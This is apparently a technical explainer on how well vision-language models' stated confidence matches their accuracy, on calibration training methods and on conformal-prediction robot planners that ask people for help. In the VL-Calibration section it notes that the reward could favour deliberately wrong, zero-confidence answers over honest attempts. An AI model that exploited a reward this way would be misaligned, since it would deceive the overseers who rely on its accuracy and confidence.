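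Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Token probability separated its correct answers from its errors much better than stated confidence did. Under strong glare, where the model was right 87% of the time, token probability had an AUROC of 0.91 and stated confidence 0.69. In moderately dark photographs, the figures were 0.92 and 0.61. The model made only one mistake on clean photographs, so the AUROCs there, 0.92 for token probability and 0.49 for stated confidence, show only where that one wrong answer ranked. SmolVLM's token probabilities were less useful, and in several conditions Ferdous could not distinguish their AUROC from chance.

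In very dark photographs, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but its average stated confidence fell by only 0.029 and its average token probability by only 0.057. Temperature scaling made the overconfidence worse. The model was slightly underconfident on clean photographs, so the fitted correction raised its confidence, which increased the ECE of stated confidence in the darkest photographs from 0.650 to 0.756. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model answers, since a confidence threshold applied afterwards would miss most of these errors.

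Token probability is therefore worth trying where it is available, but how well it works depends on the model and the task. Qwen2-VL's token probabilities ranked its errors well on most of these food photographs, but those of the larger Qwen2.5-VL were useless in the *Edge Reliability Gap* test.

### A broad test of stated confidence in 2025

In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025), Xuan, Zeng and colleagues tested models' stated confidence on university-level questions with images, lecture videos, factual questions about pictures, and visual mathematics. They divided the models into three groups. Instruction-tuned models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL, are trained to follow requests. Text reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, write out intermediate steps before answering. Xuan and colleagues call OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini visual reasoning models because they also use images in their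 reasoning.

Most models in the first two groups had an ECE above 0.25 on most of the tests, and the error was nearly always overconfidence. The table gives results for MathVision, a set of competition problems with diagrams, and for IsoBench, which presents the same problem either as an image or as text.

| Model | MathVision accuracy | MathVision ECE | IsoBench ECE, image | IsoBench ECE, text |
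|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 56.0% | 0.111 | 0.037 | 0.081 |
| o4-mini | 52.4% | 0.327 | 0.110 | 0.058 |
| o1 | 51.0% | 0.447 | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.0% | 0.535 | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 40.8% | 0.580 | 0.431 | 0.200 |

GPT-4.1 answered 43% of the MathVision problems correctly and had an ECE of 0.535. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence was about 97%. o3 was only five percentage points more accurate than o1, but its ECE was a quarter of o1's.

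IsoBench helps separate the effect of the image from the difficulty of the problem. On its mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-VL 72B had an ECE of 0.008 with text and 0.353 with images. Xuan and colleagues attribute such gaps to models losing accuracy when they have to read a diagram but remaining just as confident. Visual reasoning seems to help, but the evidence comes from two closed models made by one company, and Xuan and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell why these models do better.

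Changing the prompt had a smaller effect. The researchers first asked the model to describe the image and rate its confidence in the description, then to solve the problem and give a second confidence rating. This reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-VL 72B on IsoBench images from 0.431 to 0.365 and raised its accuracy from 53.7% to 57.0%, but the model was still badly overconfident.

### Frontier models in 2026

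The most direct figures for 2026 come from *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a test by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI in which models name what a picture shows. Answers have to be specific, so "dog" counts as wrong for a picture of a Bichon Frise. None of the models tested got half of the 3,500 questions right. Gemini 3 Pro scored 47.4%, Kimi K2.5 46.3%, Claude Opus 4.5 36.8% and GPT-5.2 28.0%.

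All the models were overconfident. The Decoder's *best multimodal models still cant crack 50 percent* reports that Gemini 3 Pro stated a confidence of at least 95% on more than 85% of the questions. According to Moonshot AI's *Introducing WorldVQA*, the best calibrated model was Moonshot's own Kimi K2.5, with an ECE of 37.9%. These figures describe the start of the year, and developers have released newer models since.

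WorldVQA probably overstates how overconfident models are on ordinary pictures. Its makers discarded every question that all five of their screening models answered correctly, then removed some of the other easy ones. A model perfectly calibrated on pictures in general would look overconfident on a set chosen this way.

Similar models are much better calibrated on some text tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports ECEs of 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had average calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13, while several other models had errors above 0.4. These tests differ from WorldVQA in difficulty as well as in the use of images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of vision, but it does show that a low ECE on text is weak evidence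 that the same model's confidence in what a camera shows can be trusted.

### VL-Calibration and its two scores

A model that gets a geometry problem wrong may have misread an angle in the diagram, or read it correctly and made a mistake in the algebra. A single confidence of 0.4 does not show which happened, and a clearer picture would help only with the misreading. Xiao and colleagues also argue that a single score tends to reflect what is plausible as language, so a model can be confident in fluent reasoning that starts from a misread image. Their method trains a VLM to give separate scores for its reading of the image and its reasoning.

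The model describes the image, reasons from the description and answers. It then gives a visual score v and a reasoning score r, both from 0 to 10, which the method divides by 10. Their harmonic mean is the overall confidence:

Φ = 2vr / (v + r).

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower score. With v = 0.2 and r = 0.9, it is 0.33, while the ordinary average is 0.55.

Training the visual score is difficult because the training problems come with correct answers but not with correct descriptions of the images. Xiao and colleagues construct a substitute from the model's own token probabilities. They compare the probabilities it gives to its description with the original image and with an image in which random patches cover 80% of the area. If the probabilities hardly change, the description probably owes little to the image. They call the size of this change D (a Kullback–Leibler divergence).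 They also calculate the entropy H, which is low when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens. The certainty of the description is then

S = log D − log H,

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. It is high when the description depends on the image and the model puts most of its probability on the words it chose. The researchers tested this on 1,500 descriptions that Gemini 3 Pro had marked as correct or incorrect, and S separated the two with an AUROC of 0.746.

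Finally, they rescale S to a target s between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the values for the other descriptions in the same training batch. Because s ranks descriptions rather than giving the probability that they are correct, a description of average certainty gets a target of about 0.5 even if nearly all the descriptions in the batch are correct.

The training method is reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. The model makes eight attempts at each problem. With A equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for an attempt is

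R = A − 2(Φ − A)² − 0.4(v − s)².

The first term rewards accuracy, the second is a Brier penalty on the overall confidence, and the third pulls the visual score towards its target. Without the visual term, a correct answer at confidence 0.9 gets a reward of 0.98, a wrong answer at 0.1 gets −0.02, and a wrong answer at 0.9 gets −1.62. A further adjustment increases the penalty on uncertain words in the descriptions of unsuccessful attempts by up to 10%.

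With these weights, a deliberately wrong answer can earn more than an honest attempt. If the model has a 40% chance of being right and states 40% confidence, its expected reward is 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. Accuracy rose during training, so the model does not seem to have exploited this on a large scale, but it is a reason to check accuracy on hard problems as well as calibration.

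Xiao and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-VL on 12,000 problems and averaged the results over 13 tests. The table shows how the parts of the method contributed for the four-billion-parameter (4B) model. RLCR, an earlier method, rewards accuracy and puts a Brier penalty on a single confidence score.

| Version of Qwen3-VL-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
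| RLCR with one score | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Two scores, no visual target | 70.1% | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Two scores and visual target | 71.5% | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Full VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy and ECE came from reinforcement learning with a Brier penalty, which RLCR already used. Splitting the score made almost no difference until the visual score had its own target. For the 8B model, VL-Calibration reduced ECE from 0.401 to 0.071 and raised accuracy from 61.0% to 76.1%, while the best earlier method reached an ECE of 0.171 and an accuracy of 73.1%. The 4B model still had an ECE of 0.335 on MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level knowledge.

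In another test, the researchers removed the images from a set of mathematics problems. The trained 4B model's average confidence fell from 0.834 to 0.218, whereas the untrained model's fell only from 0.926 to 0.698. The trained model's confidence clearly depends on whether there is an image, but this test does not show that it depends on whether the model has read the image correctly.

### Does the confidence depend on the reasoning?

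In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence depends on the description and reasoning it has just written, which they call its trajectory. They examined VL-Calibration and several other methods, and proposed two trajectory-grounding scores (TGS).

TGS-self compares the confidence with and without access to the model's own trajectory:

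TGS-self = average of (confidence with the trajectory visible − confidence with it hidden).

The researchers hide the trajectory by blocking the model's attention to its tokens, while leaving the question, image and answer visible. They compute each confidence from the probabilities the model gives to the scores from 0 to 10, so they can detect changes too small to alter the stated score.

TGS-pair compares the confidence after a good trajectory with the confidence after a flawed one:

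TGS-pair = average of (confidence after the good version − confidence after the flawed version).

The researchers built about 18,300 sets of paired trajectories from ten existing tests, mostly of mathematics. They gave a large VLM the correct answer, and it wrote a sound description and line of reasoning leading to that answer. The researchers then made three versions, each with one error. The first has a false detail in the description, such as a wrong number or colour. The second has an arithmetic or logical mistake in the reasoning but keeps the correct final answer. The third has sound reasoning but a wrong final answer. TGS-pair is the average over the three types of error.

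| Model | ECE | AUROC | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.432 | 0.537 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| With VL-Calibration | 0.116 | 0.764 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.402 | 0.561 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| With VL-Calibration | 0.081 | 0.768 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

VL-Calibration greatly improved ECE and AUROC but did not raise either grounding score. After training, hiding the trajectory slightly raised the average confidence, though for the 4B model the increase is within the margin of error. Confidence was only about 0.05 to 0.07 higher for a good trajectory than for a flawed one.

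Yang and colleagues interpret a TGS-self near zero as a sign that the model ignores its trajectory, but a model that is perfectly calibrated both with and without its trajectory would also score zero. If such a model answers 70% of questions correctly, its average confidence is 0.7 in both conditions, even if the trajectory raises its confidence in every correct answer and lowers it in every wrong one. The answer also stays visible when the trajectory is hidden, and may carry some of the same information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work finding that text-only models compute confidence while generating an answer and store it near the answer tokens.

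TGS-pair is better evidence because one version of each pair is known to contain an error. However, when the error is in the description or the reasoning, the final answer is still correct, so high confidence is appropriate for a model that rates only the answer. VL-Calibration's visual score is meant to rate the description, so it should fall when the description is wrong. Yet in the results by type of error, confidence responded least to false details in the description. Some of the errors may be hard to notice, since another VLM identified the flawed version in only 72% to 76% of a sample of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

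Two further tests support the main finding. When the researchers replaced one candidate answer with another, the 4B model's spread of confidence barely changed in 58% to 72% of comparisons before VL-Calibration and in 78% to 89% afterwards. They also measured the trained model's confidence just before and after phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck", which appeared in 57.2% of its trajectories. Confidence did not consistently fall after these phrases. A fall is not always appropriate, because a recheck can correct a mistake, but in one example the untrained model hesitated six times, reached a wrong answer and still gave its confidence as 9 out of 10.

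### Why ECE and AUROC miss this

ECE and AUROC use only the model's confidence and whether each answer was right, so a model can do well on both by recognising which kinds of question it usually gets right. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and the model answers 90% of them correctly, while the other half are hard and it answers 30% of them correctly. If it reports 0.9 on every easy question and 0.3 on every hard one, its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.81, higher than VL-Calibration's. But its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones among the easy questions, and wouldn't change if the model misread the picture.

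Confidence of this kind can still be useful, because a robot that asks for help with every hard task will avoid many failures. But when the model meets different questions or worse images, its past success rates may no longer apply. Yang and colleagues tried the trained models on samples from two broader tests of visual understanding, MM-Vet and GQA. VL-Calibration made the 4B model's ECE slightly worse, raising it from 0.317 to 0.352 on MM-Vet and from 0.200 to 0.223 on GQA. It improved the 8B model's ECE on both, but only to 0.344 and 0.246, far above the 0.081 that model achieved on the ten main tests.

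*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* argues that calibration is the wrong standard for confidence stated in words. It compares such a statement to a witness's testimony, which should rest on reasons and change when contrary evidence appears. Sensitivity to evidence is worth testing separately, as the grounding scores are meant to do, but a robot that uses its stated confidence to choose between acting and asking for help still needs that confidence to be calibrated.

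### Filtering claims to meet an error rate

*IntroConformal* uses confidence to remove doubtful statements from an answer. A VLM describes a picture, and a separate language model divides the description into short claims, such as "there is a red car" and "the car is parked". For each claim, Atabuzzaman and colleagues ask the original VLM whether it is true of the image and compute

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

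from the probabilities of the first token of its reply. The method deletes every claim whose score falls below a threshold.

This score separated true from false claims with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the model and task, compared with 0.49 to 0.65 for the average probability of the claim's own tokens. Asking about a finished claim therefore gives a better signal than the probability of its wording, but it requires one extra pass through the model per claim. The method also needs the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", so it doesn't work with closed models whose providers withhold them.

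The researchers set the threshold using a form of conformal prediction on 400 images with labelled claims. They aim for an error rate of 10% and subtract a margin of 5.4 percentage points to allow for chance in the sample. A threshold qualifies only if, on average across the 400 answers, at most 4.6% of the remaining claims are false. They choose the lowest qualifying threshold to keep as many claims as possible.

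With up to 20,000 candidate thresholds, some could qualify by luck. Correcting for this raises the guaranteed limit on the average share of false claims in new filtered answers from 10% to 17.0%, and this limit holds with a probability of at least 90%. The guarantee applies only if the new images resemble the calibration images and the model stays the same. It also depends on the labels, most of which came from GPT models. A person who reviewed 372 of the claims in two of the three tasks agreed with 86% of the labels.

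The guarantee applies to the average over many answers, so a single answer may contain a larger share of false claims. If the filter removes every claim from an answer, that answer counts as having no errors. In nine tests, the measured error rate ranged from 0.3% to 7.5%, well within the guarantee, but the lowest rate came from a test in which the filter emptied 78% of the answers. When LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, described everyday scenes, the filter emptied 25% of the answers and the error rate was 5.4%, or about 7.2% among the answers that still had content.

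The filter also deletes many true claims. In the LLaVA-1.5 test, it caught 97.4% of the false claims, but about 59% of the claims it deleted were true. With the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, it left no answer empty and caught 79.4% of the false claims, but about 88% of the claims it deleted were true, partly because that model makes fewer false claims. The measured error rate does not count omissions, so it does not rise if the filter deletes a true claim that there is a glass at the edge of the table, even though a robot that relies on the description may knock the glass over.

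## KnowNo, a robot planner that asks for help

KnowNo is a robot planner that asks a person for help when more than one possible action passes a confidence threshold. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), of Princeton University and Google DeepMind, presented it in *Robots That Ask For Help*. Like the claim filter IntroConformal, KnowNo sets its threshold by conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to guarantee an error rate. The planner is a large language model that reads a written description of the scene.

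### Two bowls and a microwave

Suppose a person tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire. KnowNo handles the instruction in four steps:

1. The language model reads the list of objects, the instruction and a few examples from other scenes, and writes four different next steps. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order.
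2. The model reads the five options as a multiple-choice question and answers with a single letter. Its token probabilities for the letters A to E are its confidence in each option.
3. KnowNo keeps every option whose confidence reaches the threshold. The options that remain form the prediction set.
4. If the set holds exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose, and the person halts the robot if the right option is missing.

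If the model gives 0.5 to the plastic bowl, 0.4 to the metal bowl and 0.1 to the other three options together, a threshold of 0.3 leaves both bowls in the set, so the robot asks which one the person means. If the model gives 0.85 to the plastic bowl and 0.1 to the metal one, the robot goes ahead with the plastic bowl.

The multiple-choice format reduces the effect of an option's wording and length on its score. Ren and colleagues also tested scoring each option by the probability of its full text. On instructions with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", the set then averaged 4.06 options and the robot asked for help every time. When options were scored by their single-letter labels, the set averaged 2.17 options and the robot asked in 79% of trials.

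### Setting the threshold by conformal prediction

The model's probabilities may be badly calibrated, so nobody can tell in advance how often a threshold of 0.3 will keep the correct option. Conformal prediction finds a suitable threshold by trying the model on N calibration situations in which a person has marked the correct option. Each situation i gets a nonconformity score,

sᵢ = 1 − f(correct option),

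where f is the model's confidence. The score is high when the model gave the correct option little probability. The user chooses an acceptable error rate ε, and the procedure sorts the scores and takes as its cutoff

q = the k-th smallest score, with k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉.

The brackets mean rounding up. In statistical terms, q is the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉/N quantile of the calibration scores. In a new situation, the prediction set is

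C = {options y for which 1 − f(y) ≤ q}.

With 19 calibration situations and an error rate of 0.1, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the cutoff is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 stays in the set. The plastic bowl has a confidence of 0.5 and the metal bowl has 0.4, so both stay.

The set is guaranteed to contain the correct option with probability at least 1 − ε, a property called coverage. This guarantee follows from exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that exchangeability alone is enough.

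The proof takes a few lines. Add the new situation's score, calculated for its unknown correct option, to the 19 calibration scores. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the sorted list. It is at or below the 18th smallest calibration score exactly when it takes one of the first 18 places. Therefore

P(the correct option is in C) = 18/20 = 0.9.

In general the probability is k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − ε because k is rounded up. Ties between scores can only raise it. With too few examples, the guarantee still holds but the method rules out no options. For eight examples and an error rate of 0.1, the cutoff would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, so it is set to infinity and every option stays.

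The proof does not depend on the quality of the model. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, note that even random scores give valid coverage, but the sets then contain random options and are too large to be useful. Ren and colleagues saw a milder case of this when they replaced their usual model, Google's PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E regardless of the options. The correct plan rate still met the 85% target, but the robot needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

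Conformal prediction gives a success rate for sets of options, whereas Platt and temperature scaling adjust the probabilities of individual options. The 0.5 that the model gave to the plastic bowl therefore stays the same and may be as unreliable as before. A weak model has to ask more questions to reach that success rate.

If the model's confidences are the true probabilities, the method also gives the smallest average set among all methods with the same coverage. Smaller sets don't always mean fewer questions, because the robot still has to ask when a set shrinks from four options to two. With an instruction-tuned version of PaLM-2L, the average set in the kitchen tasks shrank from 2.22 to 1.86 options, but the robot asked just as often.

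### One calibration set, many new situations

The 90% in the example is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new situations. But a developer calibrates once and keeps the threshold, and an unlucky set of 19 examples can give a threshold that removes the correct option more than 10% of the time.

The size of this risk has an exact formula. Once q is fixed, the true coverage is F(q), the share of new situations whose correct option scores q or less. Applying F to the calibration scores turns them into N draws spread uniformly between 0 and 1, provided that the scores are independent and have no ties. The k-th smallest of N uniform draws follows a Beta distribution, so, as *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) derives,

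coverage for a fixed calibration set ~ Beta(k, N + 1 − k).

For N = 19 and k = 18, the mean is 0.9, but about one calibration set in twelve gives coverage below 0.8.

Ren and colleagues calibrate with 400 examples. They lower the error rate in the formula until the coverage has a 99% probability, over the choice of examples, of reaching their target. For a target of 85%, they set the error rate to about 11% instead of 15%. The developer can then keep the same threshold for all new situations. Labelling the 400 examples took about an hour and a half for tasks with one decision and four hours for tasks with several.

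### Plans with several steps

Sorting three objects requires at least three decisions, and a given coverage rate at each step does not guarantee the same rate for the whole task. If each prediction set contained the correct action 75% of the time, independently of the others, all three sets would contain it only 42% of the time. The steps aren't exchangeable either, because each action changes the scene that the planner receives next.

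KnowNo treats a whole sequence as one calibration case and gives it the model's lowest confidence in a correct action:

f(sequence) = minₜ f(correct action at step t).

If the model gives the three correct actions confidences of 0.9, 0.35 and 0.8, the sequence has a confidence of 0.35 and a score of 0.65. All three confidences reach the threshold exactly when the lowest one does. The robot can therefore apply the same threshold at every step, before later observations are available, and the guarantee still covers the complete plan.

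The argument holds even though the calibration sequences contain only correct actions and a robot that has made a mistake may face a scene unlike any of them. As long as each set contains the correct action, the robot takes that action, either alone or with help, and stays within the kind of sequence used for calibration. Its first departure from such a sequence is a failure already included in the error rate.

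This method lets the hardest step set the threshold for all of them, so the robot may ask needless questions at the easier steps. (The failure detectors SAFE and TDQC use alarm bands that vary over time.)

Some instructions have several acceptable answers. For example, a person who asks for a soda might be happy with either Coke or Sprite. In these cases, KnowNo calculates the calibration score from the acceptable option with the highest confidence. The guarantee is then that the set contains at least one acceptable option, but not necessarily all of them.

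### Results in simulation and on real robots

In simulation, a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls around a table. Each instruction was vague about a name ("receptacle" for a bowl), a number ("a few") or a position ("next to"). The researchers set a target of 85% and ran 200 trials for each method and type of instruction.

KnowNo stayed closest to the target overall. It asked for help in 18% of the trials with vague names, 69% of those with vague positions and 79% of those with vague numbers. Simple Set uses the same confidences but treats them as accurate probabilities, adding options from the most likely downwards until their total passes 1 − ε. It did not reach the target consistently. For the same success rate, KnowNo needed up to 24% less help in some conditions.

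Another method, Ensemble Set, put each question to the model with 20 different sets of examples and used the share of answers each option received as the confidence in that option. It did well at some success levels but required 20 times the computation. Sometimes none of the 20 answers was the correct option, which gave that option a confidence of zero, and the robot could not recover it by asking for help more often.

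Ren and colleagues then tested KnowNo on physical robots. One arm sorted toy food onto two plates according to a simulated person's tastes, with a target success rate of 75%. A mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched objects, put them away or threw them out, with a target of 85%. To compare fairly how much help KnowNo and Simple Set asked for, the researchers first tuned Simple Set in simulation so that it made as many planning errors as KnowNo.

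| Robot and method | Correct plan | Task success | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting arm, KnowNo | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Sorting arm, Simple Set | 0.76 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Sorting arm, no help | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Kitchen robot, KnowNo | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Kitchen robot, Simple Set | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Kitchen robot, no help | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0 |

Help nearly doubled the sorting arm's success rate, but the arm needed it in almost every trial. This was partly because the instructions gave the person's preferences for only 10 of the 28 toys, so more than 90% of random selections of three toys included at least one that the arm could place only by guessing or asking. KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps and Simple Set at 72%. Before the adjustment, when its error rate was set to the nominal 25%, Simple Set asked at 87% of steps.

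The sorting result is good evidence that the threshold works as intended, since the rate of correct plans was within a percentage point of the target. It is weaker evidence that KnowNo saves people much work, because a person still has to be nearby for 92% of trials.

A higher success target makes the robot ask for help more often. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) try to reduce these requests in *CoFineLLM* by accounting for the threshold when they train the language model. Their training loss adds a penalty when the correct action is in the set but another action also reaches the threshold, and they recompute the threshold regularly as the model changes. The penalty does not apply when the correct action is missing, so the model first learns to be right and then to rule out alternatives. In tests on robot planning tasks, this led to smaller sets and fewer requests for help than ordinary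 fine-tuning. After training, they calibrate the model in the usual way, which preserves the guarantee.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A robot can succeed in 85% of situations overall but far less often in some kinds of situation. If 90% of instructions are routine and the robot succeeds at 95% of those, it meets the target even if it fails at all the rest, which may be the ones that involve metal bowls and microwaves. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that KnowNo's type of score tends to give hard groups of cases too little coverage and easy ones too much. Calibrating each group separately would help, but it requires defining the groups and collecting enough examples of each. The guarantee also counts all failures equally, whether the robot starts a fire or puts a drink in the wrong drawer.

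The 85% target also doesn't cover how reliable the robot is when it acts without help. The kitchen robot did so in 33% of trials, and 13% of its plans were wrong overall. If all the wrong plans came from the trials without help, the robot was wrong in 39% of them. This is the worst case, and the true figure may be much lower, but the target doesn't rule it out. Failures without help are also more dangerous, because a person who is asked to choose from a list of wrong options can stop the robot.

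In one kitchen trial, the robot did the right thing even though KnowNo failed to detect that the instruction was ambiguous. A Coke and a Sprite were on the counter, with two drawers below it. The person asked the robot to put the soda in the drawer, and KnowNo kept only one option, the Coke in the top drawer. The person happened to mean that, so the trial counted as a success. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the language model's bias towards top drawers. If the person had wanted the Sprite in the bottom drawer, the robot would have done the wrong thing without asking.

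The proof also holds only if a person is available and always answers correctly. If people had answered 5% of the kitchen robot's questions wrongly, the rate of correct plans would have fallen by up to three percentage points. Delayed answers are another problem, and people who help many machines at once can become overloaded, as happened with Waymo's requests for confirmation during the San Francisco blackout.

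Ren and colleagues assume that the text describes the objects correctly and that the robot can carry out whatever plan it chooses. Neither assumption fully held in their experiments. The object detector often confused dark toys such as the peanut butter and the meat patty, so the researchers avoided putting them in the same trial. In the kitchen, only about 86% of the robot's movements succeeded. Multiplying this by the 87% of plans that were correct gives about 75%, close to the measured task success rate of 76% and well below the 85% target. For some of the harder tasks, including those involving the plastic bowl and the microwave, the researchers gave the robot the objects' locations and used scripted movements.

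### How distribution shift breaks the guarantee

Exchangeability fails when the robot moves to a place unlike the one where its developers calibrated it. Suppose they calibrate it in office kitchens, where the correct option has a score of 0.7 or less in 90% of situations. In a home where people use unfamiliar names for things, that share drops to 75%. The cutoff stays at 0.7, so the error rate rises from 10% to 25%, and the procedure doesn't detect the change.

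The robot does not necessarily ask more questions in the new home. If the model is confidently wrong and gives 0.8 to the metal bowl and 0.1 to the plastic one, only the metal bowl stays in the set, and the robot puts it in the microwave without asking. Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling has the same weakness.

When the distribution of scores shifts, coverage cannot fall by more than the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. At a distance of 0.1, 90% coverage could fall no lower than 80%. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies a bound of this kind to the situations in which a robot policy makes errors. It notes that a change in the surroundings does no harm if the distribution of errors stays much the same, for example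 when the robot starts farther from the obstacles. But to use the bound as a safety margin, a developer needs to know how large the shift might be.

Recalibrating in the new place is one way to restore the guarantee. Ren and colleagues imagine robots collecting examples with their users at home. This would fit the threshold to the household, but its members would have to label the examples. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman (2026) proposes a less laborious method for changes that the robot can measure, such as traffic density. A generative model produces synthetic data for the density that the robot observes, and the planner calibrates on that data. A more cautious form of conformal prediction allows for differences between the synthetic data and the real world. The method would not help with a change that nobody had thought to measure.

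### Checking whether the robot can do the task

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) addresses KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Its method, uncertainty-aware policy steering, uses a VLM to judge movements that the robot's own policy proposes, and allows for the possibility that none of them will work.

The experiments use a diffusion policy, which generates movements by removing noise from random values step by step. It proposes ten sequences of movements based on the current camera images. A network called a world model then predicts what the cameras would see after each sequence. One VLM, Gemini 3 Flash, describes these predicted outcomes in words, for example "Robot inserts the block into the back right hole." The system merges descriptions with the same meaning and adds the option "none of the above". Another VLM,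 the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, then judges how well each option fits the instruction.

Conformal prediction turns these judgements into a set, and the robot's response depends on what the set contains:

- If it contains a single movement, the robot executes it.
- If it contains several options, the robot asks a question in words, rewrites the instruction to include the answer, and judges the options again.
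- If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over the arm and correct its movements by remote control.

The researchers use the physical corrections to train a small additional network that adjusts the original policy's movements. The questions therefore deal with aleatoric uncertainty and the corrections with epistemic uncertainty. KnowNo can only ask questions, which doesn't help a robot that has identified the hole the person means but can't get the block into it.

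An overconfident VLM makes the sets too large, because conformal prediction must lower its threshold to compensate, and the robot then asks too often. Yuan and colleagues therefore adjust the VLM's judgement before calibration. They ask it to list what the person might mean, to estimate the probability of each meaning θ, and to judge the options separately under each one. The final probability of an option y is

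P(y) = Σ_θ P(y | descriptions, θ) · P(θ | instruction).

Suppose a person says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and all ten proposed movements use the right-hand hole. A VLM asked directly tends to choose the right-hand hole and ignore the possibility that the person is left-handed. Now let it give right-handedness a probability of 0.8. If the person is right-handed, it gives the right-hand hole 0.95 and "none of the above" 0.05, and if the person is left-handed, the other way round. The right-hand hole ends up with 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77 and "none of the above" with 0.23, which may be enough to keep both in the set and make the robot ask. (These numbers are illustrative.)

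In the researchers' tests, this gave the best balance between coverage and the number of questions. Prompting the VLM to reason step by step and then state its probabilities worked badly because it labeled almost everything ambiguous, so the robot asked questions in nearly every case.

Yuan and colleagues also calculate the calibration score differently from KnowNo. When several options fit the instruction, they use the one with the lowest confidence, so the guarantee is that the set contains all the suitable options. This makes the robot less likely to guess the way KnowNo did with the Coke and the top drawer, but a person who doesn't care which soda arrives will have to answer more questions.

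### Results of uncertainty-aware policy steering

The researchers calibrated the system on 80 pairs of a starting scene and an instruction, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85%. They tested it on putting a cup in one of two bins, inserting a block into one of two holes, and placing a nut on a peg in simulation. The table gives success rates first for straightforward instructions, then for ambiguous ones. Forewarn is an earlier method in which an uncalibrated VLM chooses among the movements.

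| Task | Original policy | Forewarn | Calibrated, with questions | After physical corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 35% / 35% | 80% / 50% | 85% / 65% | 90% / 80% |
| Block | 30% / 30% | 65% / 40% | 70% / 55% | 75% / 70% |
| Simulated nut | 45% / 25% | 65% / 25% | 60% / 55% | 70% / 65% |

On straightforward instructions, most of the improvement came from having a VLM choose the movement, and calibration changed the results by only five percentage points. On ambiguous instructions, calibrating the VLM and letting it ask questions added 15 points for the cup and the block and 30 for the nut. We would expect this pattern if the uncalibrated VLM's main fault was choosing confidently when it should have asked.

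Each percentage comes from 20 trials, so one trial changes it by five points. A measured success rate of 85%, or 17 out of 20, is compatible with a true rate from 62% to 97%. The calibration set is also small. With 80 examples, about one set in ten would give coverage below 80%. Ren and colleagues reduced this risk by using 400 examples and a stricter threshold.

In the cup trials, the rate of failed movements matters more for safety than the success rate. On ambiguous instructions, Forewarn chose a movement that failed in 40% of trials. With calibration and questions, this fell to 10%, and in another 25% the system correctly recognised that it needed help. After training on the physical corrections, the success rate rose from 65% to 80%, but the rate of failed movements also rose, from 10% to 20%, because the robot no longer asked for help in the cases it still could not handle. The increase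 in failed movements amounts to two trials, so it may be chance, but it is still a reason to measure them separately after retraining, even though the researchers recalibrate the VLM at that point.

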